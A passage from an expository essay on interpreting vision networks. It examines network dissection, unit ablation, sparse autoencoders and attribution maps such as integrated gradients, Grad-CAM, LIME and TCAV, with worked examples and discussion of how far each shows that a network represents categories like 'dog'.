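where the bars count pixels. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total, people labelled 3,000 pixels as "dog", and 500 pixels are in both sets. The union contains 3,500 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.14. The unit takes the name of its best-matching concept, and Bau and colleagues call it a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

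In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers, while object and part detectors were more common in the last convolutional layer. Human raters also checked the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs categorised by type of scene. They found 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people.

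To test whether single units are special, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of this layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation preserves distances and angles, and the next layer can undo it, so the network can give the same answers. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Units thus match human concepts much better than random directions do, but accuracy doesn't depend on this match. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's upper layers on rotated and unrotated activations, and the two versions reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy.

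### Object detectors without object labels

Some of these units respond to objects that have no training label. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. In their slightly different version of the method, a segmentation program marked the concepts and each unit's threshold was the top 1% of its activations. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

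One unit matched airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the scene labels. The labels did include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but pictures of these scenes don't always contain an airplane. The unit's IoU for airplanes was only 0.09. Bau and colleagues then used the unit to classify ImageNet pictures, labeling a picture as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed threshold. This separated airliners and warplanes from ImageNet's other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

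Detecting airplanes apparently helped the network tell scenes apart. The test pictures came from a different collection, so the habits of the photographers behind Places cannot easily explain the result. But airplanes usually appear against sky or tarmac in both collections, and a score of 85.6% leaves room for many errors. The result is better evidence that the unit responds to something varied airplanes share than that it stays inactive whenever there is no airplane.

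How such units change during training gives some idea of what they detect. Zhou, Bau and colleagues followed individual units in AlexNet and found two that first detected roads, then became detectors for cars and airplanes respectively. When they trained an ImageNet network further on Places, one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed concept, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours, while only 13 moved to a similar type of object. A unit labelled "dog" may therefore have depended largely on visual properties that dogs share with other things.

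### How much overlap is enough

Freiesleben thinks these results are much weaker than they sound. He points out that even the best units shown in *Network Dissection* have an IoU of no more than about 0.3, and that the paper gives no further explanation for its threshold of 0.04. By his account, only a small fraction of the units in ResNet pass the threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some of these match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

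Overlap scores are modest even for units considered good detectors. Zhou, Bau and colleagues single out the bus and airplane detectors in ResNet and DenseNet as especially good because they score above 0.25. Units can score higher for simple patterns. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, list an AlexNet unit that scores 0.47 for polka dots, while the best score for an animal in the same list is 0.305, for elephants.

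Bau and colleagues defend the threshold only by saying that changing it alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. That makes the threshold suitable for comparing networks, but it doesn't justify calling any particular unit a detector.

Freiesleben describes the IoU threshold of 0.04 as highlighting the same regions "in 4% of cases", which is misleading. A unit marks only 0.5% of all positions, so for a concept that fills 5% of the image area, the IoU would be only 0.10 even if every marked pixel lay on the concept. To score 0.04 for this concept, the unit must have about 42% of its marked area on it, whereas a randomly placed region would have 5%. For a concept that fills 0.5% of the image area, about 8% is enough. Both results are far above chance, but in the second case the unit's strongest responses are mostly to other things.

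The large number of units per concept is evidence against the idea that each concept has its own unit. It is less of a problem for category-level representations in general, because many units together could form one state. Counting detectors does not show whether all 37 airplane units respond to every airplane, which would make the representation redundant, or whether some respond to wings and others to cockpits, in which case two pictures of airplanes may have no active unit in common.

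### What happens when a unit is missing

Overlap with a labelled region shows only coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's two conditions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested the second, functional role, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They ablated units one at a time by setting each unit's weights to zero.

In an AlexNet trained on Places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such effects barely change overall accuracy because, with 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy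 by over 10 points in at least one class.

This helped to settle a dispute about class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others. If $\bar x^{\,k}$ is the unit's average activation for pictures of class $k$, and $\bar x^{\,-k}$ is its average for all other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity}_k = \frac{\bar x^{\,k} - \bar x^{\,-k}}{\bar x^{\,k} + \bar x^{\,-k}}.$$

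A unit whose activation averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5 for dogs. Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were no more important to overall accuracy than others, and warned that studying them might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall accuracy, but also found that removing a more selective unit tended to do more harm to accuracy on the class most affected by its removal.

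Selectivity uses averages, so it doesn't show whether all members of a class activate the unit. The unit in the example would have the same score if half the dogs produced an activation of 12 and the other half produced none.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. Removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. These results suggest a larger effect than Freiesleben expects. He finds the ablation results unconvincing and infers, from an average loss of around 8% for a class, that removing all 37 airplane units would probably harm ResNet's detection of airplanes only slightly. The 8% figure does not appear in the paper's text.

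Bau and colleagues obtained a similar result with VGG-16 in 2020. They ranked units by how much removing each one harmed the network's recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures, then removed groups of units and tested the network on other pictures.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
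| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The 20 units meet the amended version of Freiesleben's second condition well, since removing them mainly harms accuracy on one category, ski resorts. The four most important units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing just these four lowers accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. As with fur and collars, different pictures could get a high score through different units, so the 20 units don't form a single state for the category.

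Neither experiment tests Freiesleben's prediction directly, because the researchers chose units by how much damage removing them caused, rather than choosing units that all matched one concept. Removing every airplane detector might do less harm if other units carry the same information. A later section covers removing or changing a direction that runs across many units.

Networks can also work without selective units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with 50% dropout in its last convolutional layer. Removing any one unit from this network did much less damage to accuracy on individual classes, and overall accuracy was only 2% lower. Leavitt and Morcos, whose work Freiesleben describes, controlled selectivity by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised it. Penalising selectivity could improve accuracy, while rewarding it reduced accuracy. In a follow-up study,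 networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural changes to the images, but more selectivity could help against some adversarial attacks.

These results are consistent with the ablations. A network can learn to depend on selective units, but another can learn the same task with the information spread over many units, so the absence of a "dog" unit is not evidence that a network lacks a representation of dogs.

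### Pictures made to excite a unit

Network dissection can only match units to concepts that someone has labelled. Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues developed, does not need labels. A program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever way raises a chosen unit's activation $a_k$. Left to itself, this process tends to produce noisy images like adversarial examples, so the program also penalises unnatural-looking ones:

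$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the result is full of wheels, the researcher concludes that the unit detects wheels. Räz mentions visualisations in which a car detector appears to combine features for windows, car bodies and wheels.

The results depend on the starting image and the penalty. Freiesleben reproduces three visualisations of a single unit, in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Olah and colleagues call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Freiesleben questions whether three unrepresentative images can establish that the unit has any meaning, since people tend to find familiar things in ambiguous pictures.

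Single units also respond to several concepts in ordinary photographs, so visualisation is not the only cause of these combinations. Fong and Vedaldi list 13 AlexNet units that score above 0.15 for more than one concept. One matches horses, sheep and cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another matches pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums. A third matches bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley patterns, which share circular or swirling shapes. These combinations seem unrelated only if we expect units to match human categories. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such units may respond to coherent concepts that people have no word for.

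A unit's score can also overstate how well it tracks its concept. The 26 photographs that most strongly activated AlexNet's best "train" unit did not show trains. Fong and Vedaldi therefore trained a weighted combination of units for each concept, and for most concepts it was a better match than the best single unit. Accuracy at recognising whether a concept was present levelled off at about 40 to 50 units. When a combination did worse than the best single unit, the concept usually involved very small objects or had few training examples. A weighted combination is a form of linear probe, so the controls described earlier apply here, but the result suggests that AlexNet usually spreads information about a concept over dozens of units.

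### What a unit's label leaves open

Räz raises two objections to assigning concepts to units in this way, both adapted from the philosophy of science and language. One is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best explanation on a limited list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Network dissection picks the best match from a fixed list of concepts, so if a unit responds to something nobody labelled, the method gives it the closest available name or none.

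People could look at the marked regions themselves instead of relying on a list, but the same region of a picture fits many descriptions. This is the other objection, and it comes from W. V. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate. In Räz's example, we see an airplane where the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The rotation test and the raters' approval do not show which one the network detects, because an airplane fits both descriptions.

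The dissection studies contain several such cases. One GoogLeNet unit responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. The automatic method labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while people called it "horizontal lines", and it labelled another unit "chequered", which people called "windows". These differences matter for a category-level representation because a detector for white ellipsoids might find most jets in a collection but would miss a green biplane and respond to an airship.

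Räz proposes two remedies. The first is to combine methods that work in different ways. Feature visualisation relies on an optimisation process that may produce misleading images, while a linear probe trained on examples of a concept has other weaknesses, so agreement between the two would be better evidence than either alone. The second is to test the methods on artificial pictures in which the researcher has labelled the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the final category.

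Combining methods helps with errors that only one of them makes. It helps less with indeterminacy, because a unit that detects shiny tubes could produce an airplane-like visualisation and also match the labelled airplanes. Artificial pictures seem more promising, because a researcher could render tubes without wings and airplanes with unusual bodies and see which activate the unit. This test only rules out alternatives that someone has thought of.

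### Rewriting activations as sums of features

If a layer has fewer units than there are useful features to represent, it may use overlapping directions for them. This is the superposition hypothesis, and it would explain polysemantic units, since each unit would contribute to several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

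$$z = f\big(W_e(h-b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + b.$$

The numbers in $z$ say how active each feature is, $f$ replaces negative values with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. A common training objective is

$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

in which the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second discourages the use of many features. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and instead keep only the $K$ largest numbers in $z$, setting the rest to zero.

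For example, suppose a layer has two units and represents three features, with the directions (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for buses and (0.6, 0.8) for trains. The first unit is polysemantic, because it responds to both dogs and trains. The activation vector (3, 4) could be 3 times the dog direction plus 4 times the bus direction, or 5 times the train direction. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so the autoencoder encodes the vector as a train. This is wrong if the picture shows a dog beside a bus, so the method works only to the extent that few features are active at once.

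The sparsity penalty can also stop an autoencoder's feature for a broad category from activating on members of a narrower one. Suppose a network represents every dog along the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for huskies, so that a husky has the vector (1, 1). If feature directions have length 1, writing this vector as "dog" plus "husky" incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single husky feature along (0.71, 0.71) incurs only about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder may therefore learn the single husky feature, and its dog feature then does not activate for huskies, even though the network itself represents what huskies share with other dogs. This makes autoencoders an uncertain guide to hierarchies such as animal, dog and husky.

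A linear probe for "dog" doesn't have this difficulty, since its training labels group huskies with other dogs. An autoencoder has the advantage of training without labels. If one of its features responded to dogs of every breed and nothing else, the researcher's choice of labels could not have produced that feature.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on the patch vectors from six vision transformers, allowing 38 active features per patch. Five autoencoders learned 7,680 features each, and the one for the smallest transformer learned 3,840. The reconstructions captured 71% to 90% of the variation in the activations, so the features left out a considerable part of what some transformers represent.

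The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on each encoder from a different random start. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine above 0.5 with some feature in the second set. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so even matching features could differ a good deal. Between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of features recurred, and the share for DINOv3 was also about half. An individual feature may therefore depend as much on the autoencoder's training as on the encoder.

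### Can people tell what the features respond to?

Colin and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the features. Earlier studies had shown people some images that strongly activated a unit and some that hardly did, then asked which of two new images would activate it. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could apparently rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit, and more easily for the ResNet-50 than for the transformer.

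The new study avoided this problem by asking people to locate features in pictures or describe them. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, the researchers chose the three features that contributed most to a linear probe's prediction. Participants saw a visualisation of a feature and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

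The clicking score is 50 for a click where the feature's activity equals its average over the picture, and 100 for a click where its activity peaks. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

| Encoder | Training | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
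| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |

The last four are foundation models, general-purpose encoders adaptable to many tasks. People understood the features of all four less well than those of ViT-B, the label-trained encoder of the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though that model scored lowest on both clicking and agreement. The label-trained encoders also scored higher on a third measure, which used CLIP to compare each description with the photographs.

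Two checks on the method give the ranking some support. Leaving out features that did not recur in the second autoencoder changed each clicking score by at most 3.3 points. Making the heatmaps with a different method lowered all the scores, but ViT-B still ranked first.

Colin and colleagues conclude that how well people understand an encoder's features is unrelated to its performance on standard tasks, but this is hard to establish with only six encoders. The correlation between the clicking score and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant but would be a substantial trade-off if it held for more encoders. Clicking scores were higher for encoders whose features were active in a more concentrated part of the picture (correlation 0.91) and for encoders whose distances between broadly different objects more closely matched people's judgments (correlation 0.84).

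The second correlation suggests a link between understandable features and human categories, but the study did not measure whether any feature corresponds to a category. People can easily point to and name a feature that responds only to part of an object. In one of the study's examples, "stingray's bulging eyes" described a feature better than "stingray" did.

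## Attribution methods and what they say about categories

Colin and colleagues used heatmaps to show people where in a photograph a learned feature was active. Researchers make similar pictures, called attribution maps, to explain a network's answer. An attribution map marks how much each part of an image contributed to one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "dog". A map that is bright on the dog and dark elsewhere can show that the dog's region contributed most to the score, but not that the network recognised the dog as a dog. Some maps do not support conclusions even about which regions contributed most.

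### Dividing a score among pixels

The simplest method uses gradients. Let $F(x)$ be the network's score for a label on image $x$, and let $x_i$ be one pixel value. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes with that value, and the map shows its size at every pixel. This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a "dog" score is 4 times the amount of fur, up to a maximum of 2. In a picture with one unit of fur, slightly more or less fur would leave the score at 2, so the gradient is zero, even though the fur produced the whole score.

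Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following the score from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual picture:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of no fur, the gradient is 4 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is 2, which is the whole score. The values for all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a value of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the black pixels in a picture of a black dog get no credit even if the network uses them to recognize the dog.

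Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and there are $Z$ positions, the method gives each unit a weight $\alpha_k$ and adds up the units' activation maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

ResNet-50 averages each unit over 49 positions before the classification head, so the gradient at every position is the head's weight for that unit divided by 49. Before Grad-CAM drops negative values, its map therefore shows exactly how much each position added to the score. But the map has only 7 by 7 cells, and the activations in one cell can depend on a large part of the picture, so the evidence may lie outside the area a bright cell covers.

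Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

A unit with relevance 3 that received 4 from a fur unit and 2 from a collar unit passes 2 back to the fur unit and 1 to the collar unit. Each unit passes back all of its relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score. Researchers use several versions of the rule, which treat negative contributions differently and can produce different maps for the same network.

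Other methods alter the picture and record how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides a picture into patches of similar pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. Altered pictures close to the original count for more in the fit, and the sum is limited to a few patches. The patches with the largest positive weights make up the explanation. LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

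### Snow and source tags

The standard example of a shortcut is a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by snow. It comes from an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME and deliberately gave the classifier this flaw. They trained a linear classifier on activations from an early layer of an Inception network, using 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

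Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

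The experiment shows that an explanation can help people notice a shortcut they would otherwise have missed. The explanations may not account for the whole change, though, because no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without them. The experiment also doesn't show that networks learn this shortcut on their own, although Freiesleben cites it as an example of what they may learn.

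Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unintended shortcut. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was an older kind that summarises the statistics of small local patterns as Fisher vectors and applies a linear classifier to them. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above those without) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

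The network's relevance maps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps for some pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers removed it from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

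These edits are stronger evidence than the maps, because they test directly whether the tag changes the classifier's answer. The researchers used the maps to choose what to edit. But only a fifth of the pictures had the tag, so it can't explain all of the classifier's success. To find out what else the classifier used, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a clustering program on the relevance maps of all the horse pictures. The maps fell into four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other features of riding events; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures.

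The same program found a fault in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced strips of plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this earlier when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye.

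### The same map from fur and from shape

Snow, tags and padding are easy to recognise as shortcuts because they lie outside the object. A shortcut on the animal itself, such as fur texture, would be harder to recognise.

Take a picture in which four patches cover a cat and the rest cover a wall. One classifier gives each patch a value $f_i$ of 1 if it shows fur and 0 if it does not, and adds up the values. Another gives each of the four cat positions a value $p_i$ of 1 if the patch there contains the part of a cat that belongs there, and multiplies them, so that a single misplaced part brings the score to zero:

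$$F_{\text{fur}} = f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4, \qquad F_{\text{shape}} = 4\,p_1p_2p_3p_4 .$$

Both scores are 4. Now apply integrated gradients to the patch values, with a baseline at which they are all zero. For the fur classifier the gradient is 1 everywhere, so each cat patch gets 1. For the shape classifier, all four values equal $\alpha$ at a point along the path, the gradient for each is $4\alpha^3$, and

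$$\int_0^1 4\alpha^3\,d\alpha = 1 .$$

Each cat patch again gets 1 and the wall gets 0, so the two maps are identical. But repainting the cat with elephant skin lowers the fur classifier's score to 0 and leaves the shape classifier's at 4. Moving all four parts to the wrong positions lowers the shape classifier's score to 0 and leaves the fur classifier's at 4. The maps show which patches contributed to the score, but not whether the classifier used fur or shape.

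A map also describes only the pixels of a single picture. It does not identify a part of the network that is active for cats in general or show what happens when such a part is removed, so it leaves both of Freiesleben's conditions untested. Maps are better at revealing a shortcut than at ruling one out, and they can reveal one only if they depend on what the network has learned.

### Randomising the network

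Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained network. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

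Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed. Its maps for an ImageNet network stayed almost the same even after every layer had random weights.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the values had changed, so their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, this means only the digit can be highlighted, whatever the network has learned.

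In the test with shuffled labels, the networks memorised their training images, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and reached more than 95% accuracy on them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, so someone looking at that map could easily conclude that the network recognised the digit by its shape.

Later papers dispute how much the tests show about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that most of the test pictures contained one object. If an untrained network responds to whatever is in the picture, its map will mark that object, and so will the map of a trained network that uses the object. The two maps will then look alike even if the method works perfectly.

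Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which they knew the correct attribution map. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the picture from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for a network trained on the task, so the method can depend on what a network has learned. Plain gradients also passed the revised test, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

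*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) raises two further objections. First, the test gives maps better scores the more they change, and pure noise changes completely every time. The paper proves that a random map unrelated to the picture gets close to the best possible score on the usual measure of similarity. Second, randomizing the weights in the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. In a VGG-16 with random weights above layer 12, relevance maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the surface of the lake unmarked. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave it unmarked both before and after the upper weights are randomized.

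Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of pictures with blurred copies, starting with the parts that each method ranked highest. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, was better than plain or integrated gradients at identifying the parts that affected the network's output.

A method may therefore fail a randomisation test and still be useful, or pass one and be mostly noise. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from a new transformer design, HiT, changed greatly when its weights were randomised, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. Given Binder and colleagues' results, that inference needs other support, such as the effect of editing the marked regions. The similarity of maps under random weights also matters for what they show about categories, because where a map is bright depends partly on what the lower layers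 respond to, before the network has computed any category.

### Limits that follow from the mathematics

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. For any moderately flexible class of models, including neural networks, such a method may do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves.

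An example with one input shows how this can happen, though it isn't their proof. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Between those points, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 2 halfway along and then falls back to 1. Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its attribution at 1 for both models. Yet if the input increases slightly and each model continues in the same direction, the first output goes up and the second goes down, so the attribution alone can't be used to predict which will happen.

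Running each model once more with a slightly larger input would settle the question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers first define what they want to know. Evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method. Their results cover the search for misleading cues, so they apply to using maps to find shortcuts. The results show that completeness and linearity do not guarantee success, but they do not show that such maps always fail.

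*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. If every husky in the photos stood on snow, for example, one classifier could rely on the husky's build and another, equally accurate, on the snow. The paper's examples are decision trees and linear models rather than image classifiers, but the same problem appears in the experiments on shortcuts.

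### Maps for vision transformers

Researchers developed gradients and Grad-CAM mainly on convolutional networks. Transformers offer another source of maps, the attention weights that determine how much each patch's vector takes from every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers. If $A_L$ is the table of attention weights at layer $L$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, then

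$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I .$$

The CLS token's row in the final table gives the map. The rollout formula doesn't include any label's score, so for a picture of a dog and a cat, it gives the same map for both labels. The map therefore cannot show what counted as evidence for either label.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the object. The table shows first how often the attribution map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, then the share of the map's total brightness that lies on the object itself. VarGrad adds noise to the picture many times and marks where the gradient varies most.

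| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (simplified attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 82%, 44% | 65%, 30% | 66%, 38% |
| VarGrad | 98%, 58% | 76%, 40% | 92%, 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 98%, 58% | 93%, 56% | 55%, 27% |
| Random map | 59%, 18% | 59%, 18% | 59%, 18% |

Objects in ImageNet are usually large and central, so even a random point lands in the box 59% of the time. Across all eight networks, none of the six methods scored on the stricter measure put more than 60% of its brightness on the object. Grad-CAM did well on the standard transformer but did worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. The ranking of methods on one network had an average correlation of only 0.35 with the ranking on another, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The networks also differed in size, so their design may not be the only cause of these differences.

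These measures assume that a good map highlights the object. If a classifier relies on snow, a correct map would highlight the snow and get a low score. The scores therefore depend on both the quality of the map and which image features the network uses.

Removing patches is a fairer test because it measures whether the marked regions matter to the network, wherever they are. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanks out a transformer's 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. A good map should produce a large gap between the two curves. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for relevance propagation and 0.38 for BiCAM, the method the paper proposes.

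Another such measure, faithfulness correlation, may be of little use. Nishankar and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished between methods, and *HiLRP* (2026) reports that its values were indistinguishable from noise in every case where it could be computed. *HiLRP* also tested 14 methods on 10 networks and found no earlier method reliable on all families of vision transformer, so a map of a transformer needs to be checked on that particular transformer. *HiLRP* promotes its own method, but on this point it agrees with the independent comparison.

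### Attributing a score to concepts

Even a perfectly reliable map would not distinguish the fur classifier from the shape classifier. Been Kim and colleagues developed a method that asks about "fur" directly, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It works as follows:

1. Someone collects pictures that show the concept, such as close-ups of fur, and random pictures for comparison.
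2. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets at one layer. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the fur pictures, is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
3. For each picture $x$ of a class, such as "dog", the researcher computes how fast the class score would change if the activation vector moved slightly in the direction $v_C$.
4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this change is positive.

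If $h(x)$ is the activation vector, $g_k$ is the rest of the network up to the score for class $k$, and $X_k$ is the set of pictures of that class, then

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v_C, \qquad \mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|} .$$

Suppose three pictures of dogs have directional derivatives of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 for fur. Two of the three are positive, so the score is 2/3. Values of 0.001, −5 and 0.001 would also give 2/3, although fur would then barely raise the class score for two pictures and would strongly lower it for the third. Because the score ignores the size of the effects, a high score means that the direction usually raises the class score, but not necessarily by much.

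At the layer just before a linear classification head, the gradient is the head's weight vector $w_k$ for every picture, so the derivative $w_k \cdot v_C$ is also the same for every picture and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate scores are possible only at earlier layers, where the gradient varies between pictures.

Räz asks whether a network has the meaning of "dog" as well as its extension, and a high TCAV score for fur would be the sort of evidence he looks for. He also sees an advantage in letting researchers choose the concept, since they can use as many and as varied examples as they like.

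But the example pictures are all that define the concept. If all the fur pictures show animals outdoors, $v_C$ may point partly towards grass, and a high score for "dog" could come from the grass. Changing the random comparison pictures would not reveal this unless some of them also showed grass. Close-ups of fur alone and comparison pictures of grass would help. As Räz notes, the method, like a linear probe, is also limited to linear information. And the derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which may not predict the effect of removing the direction altogether.

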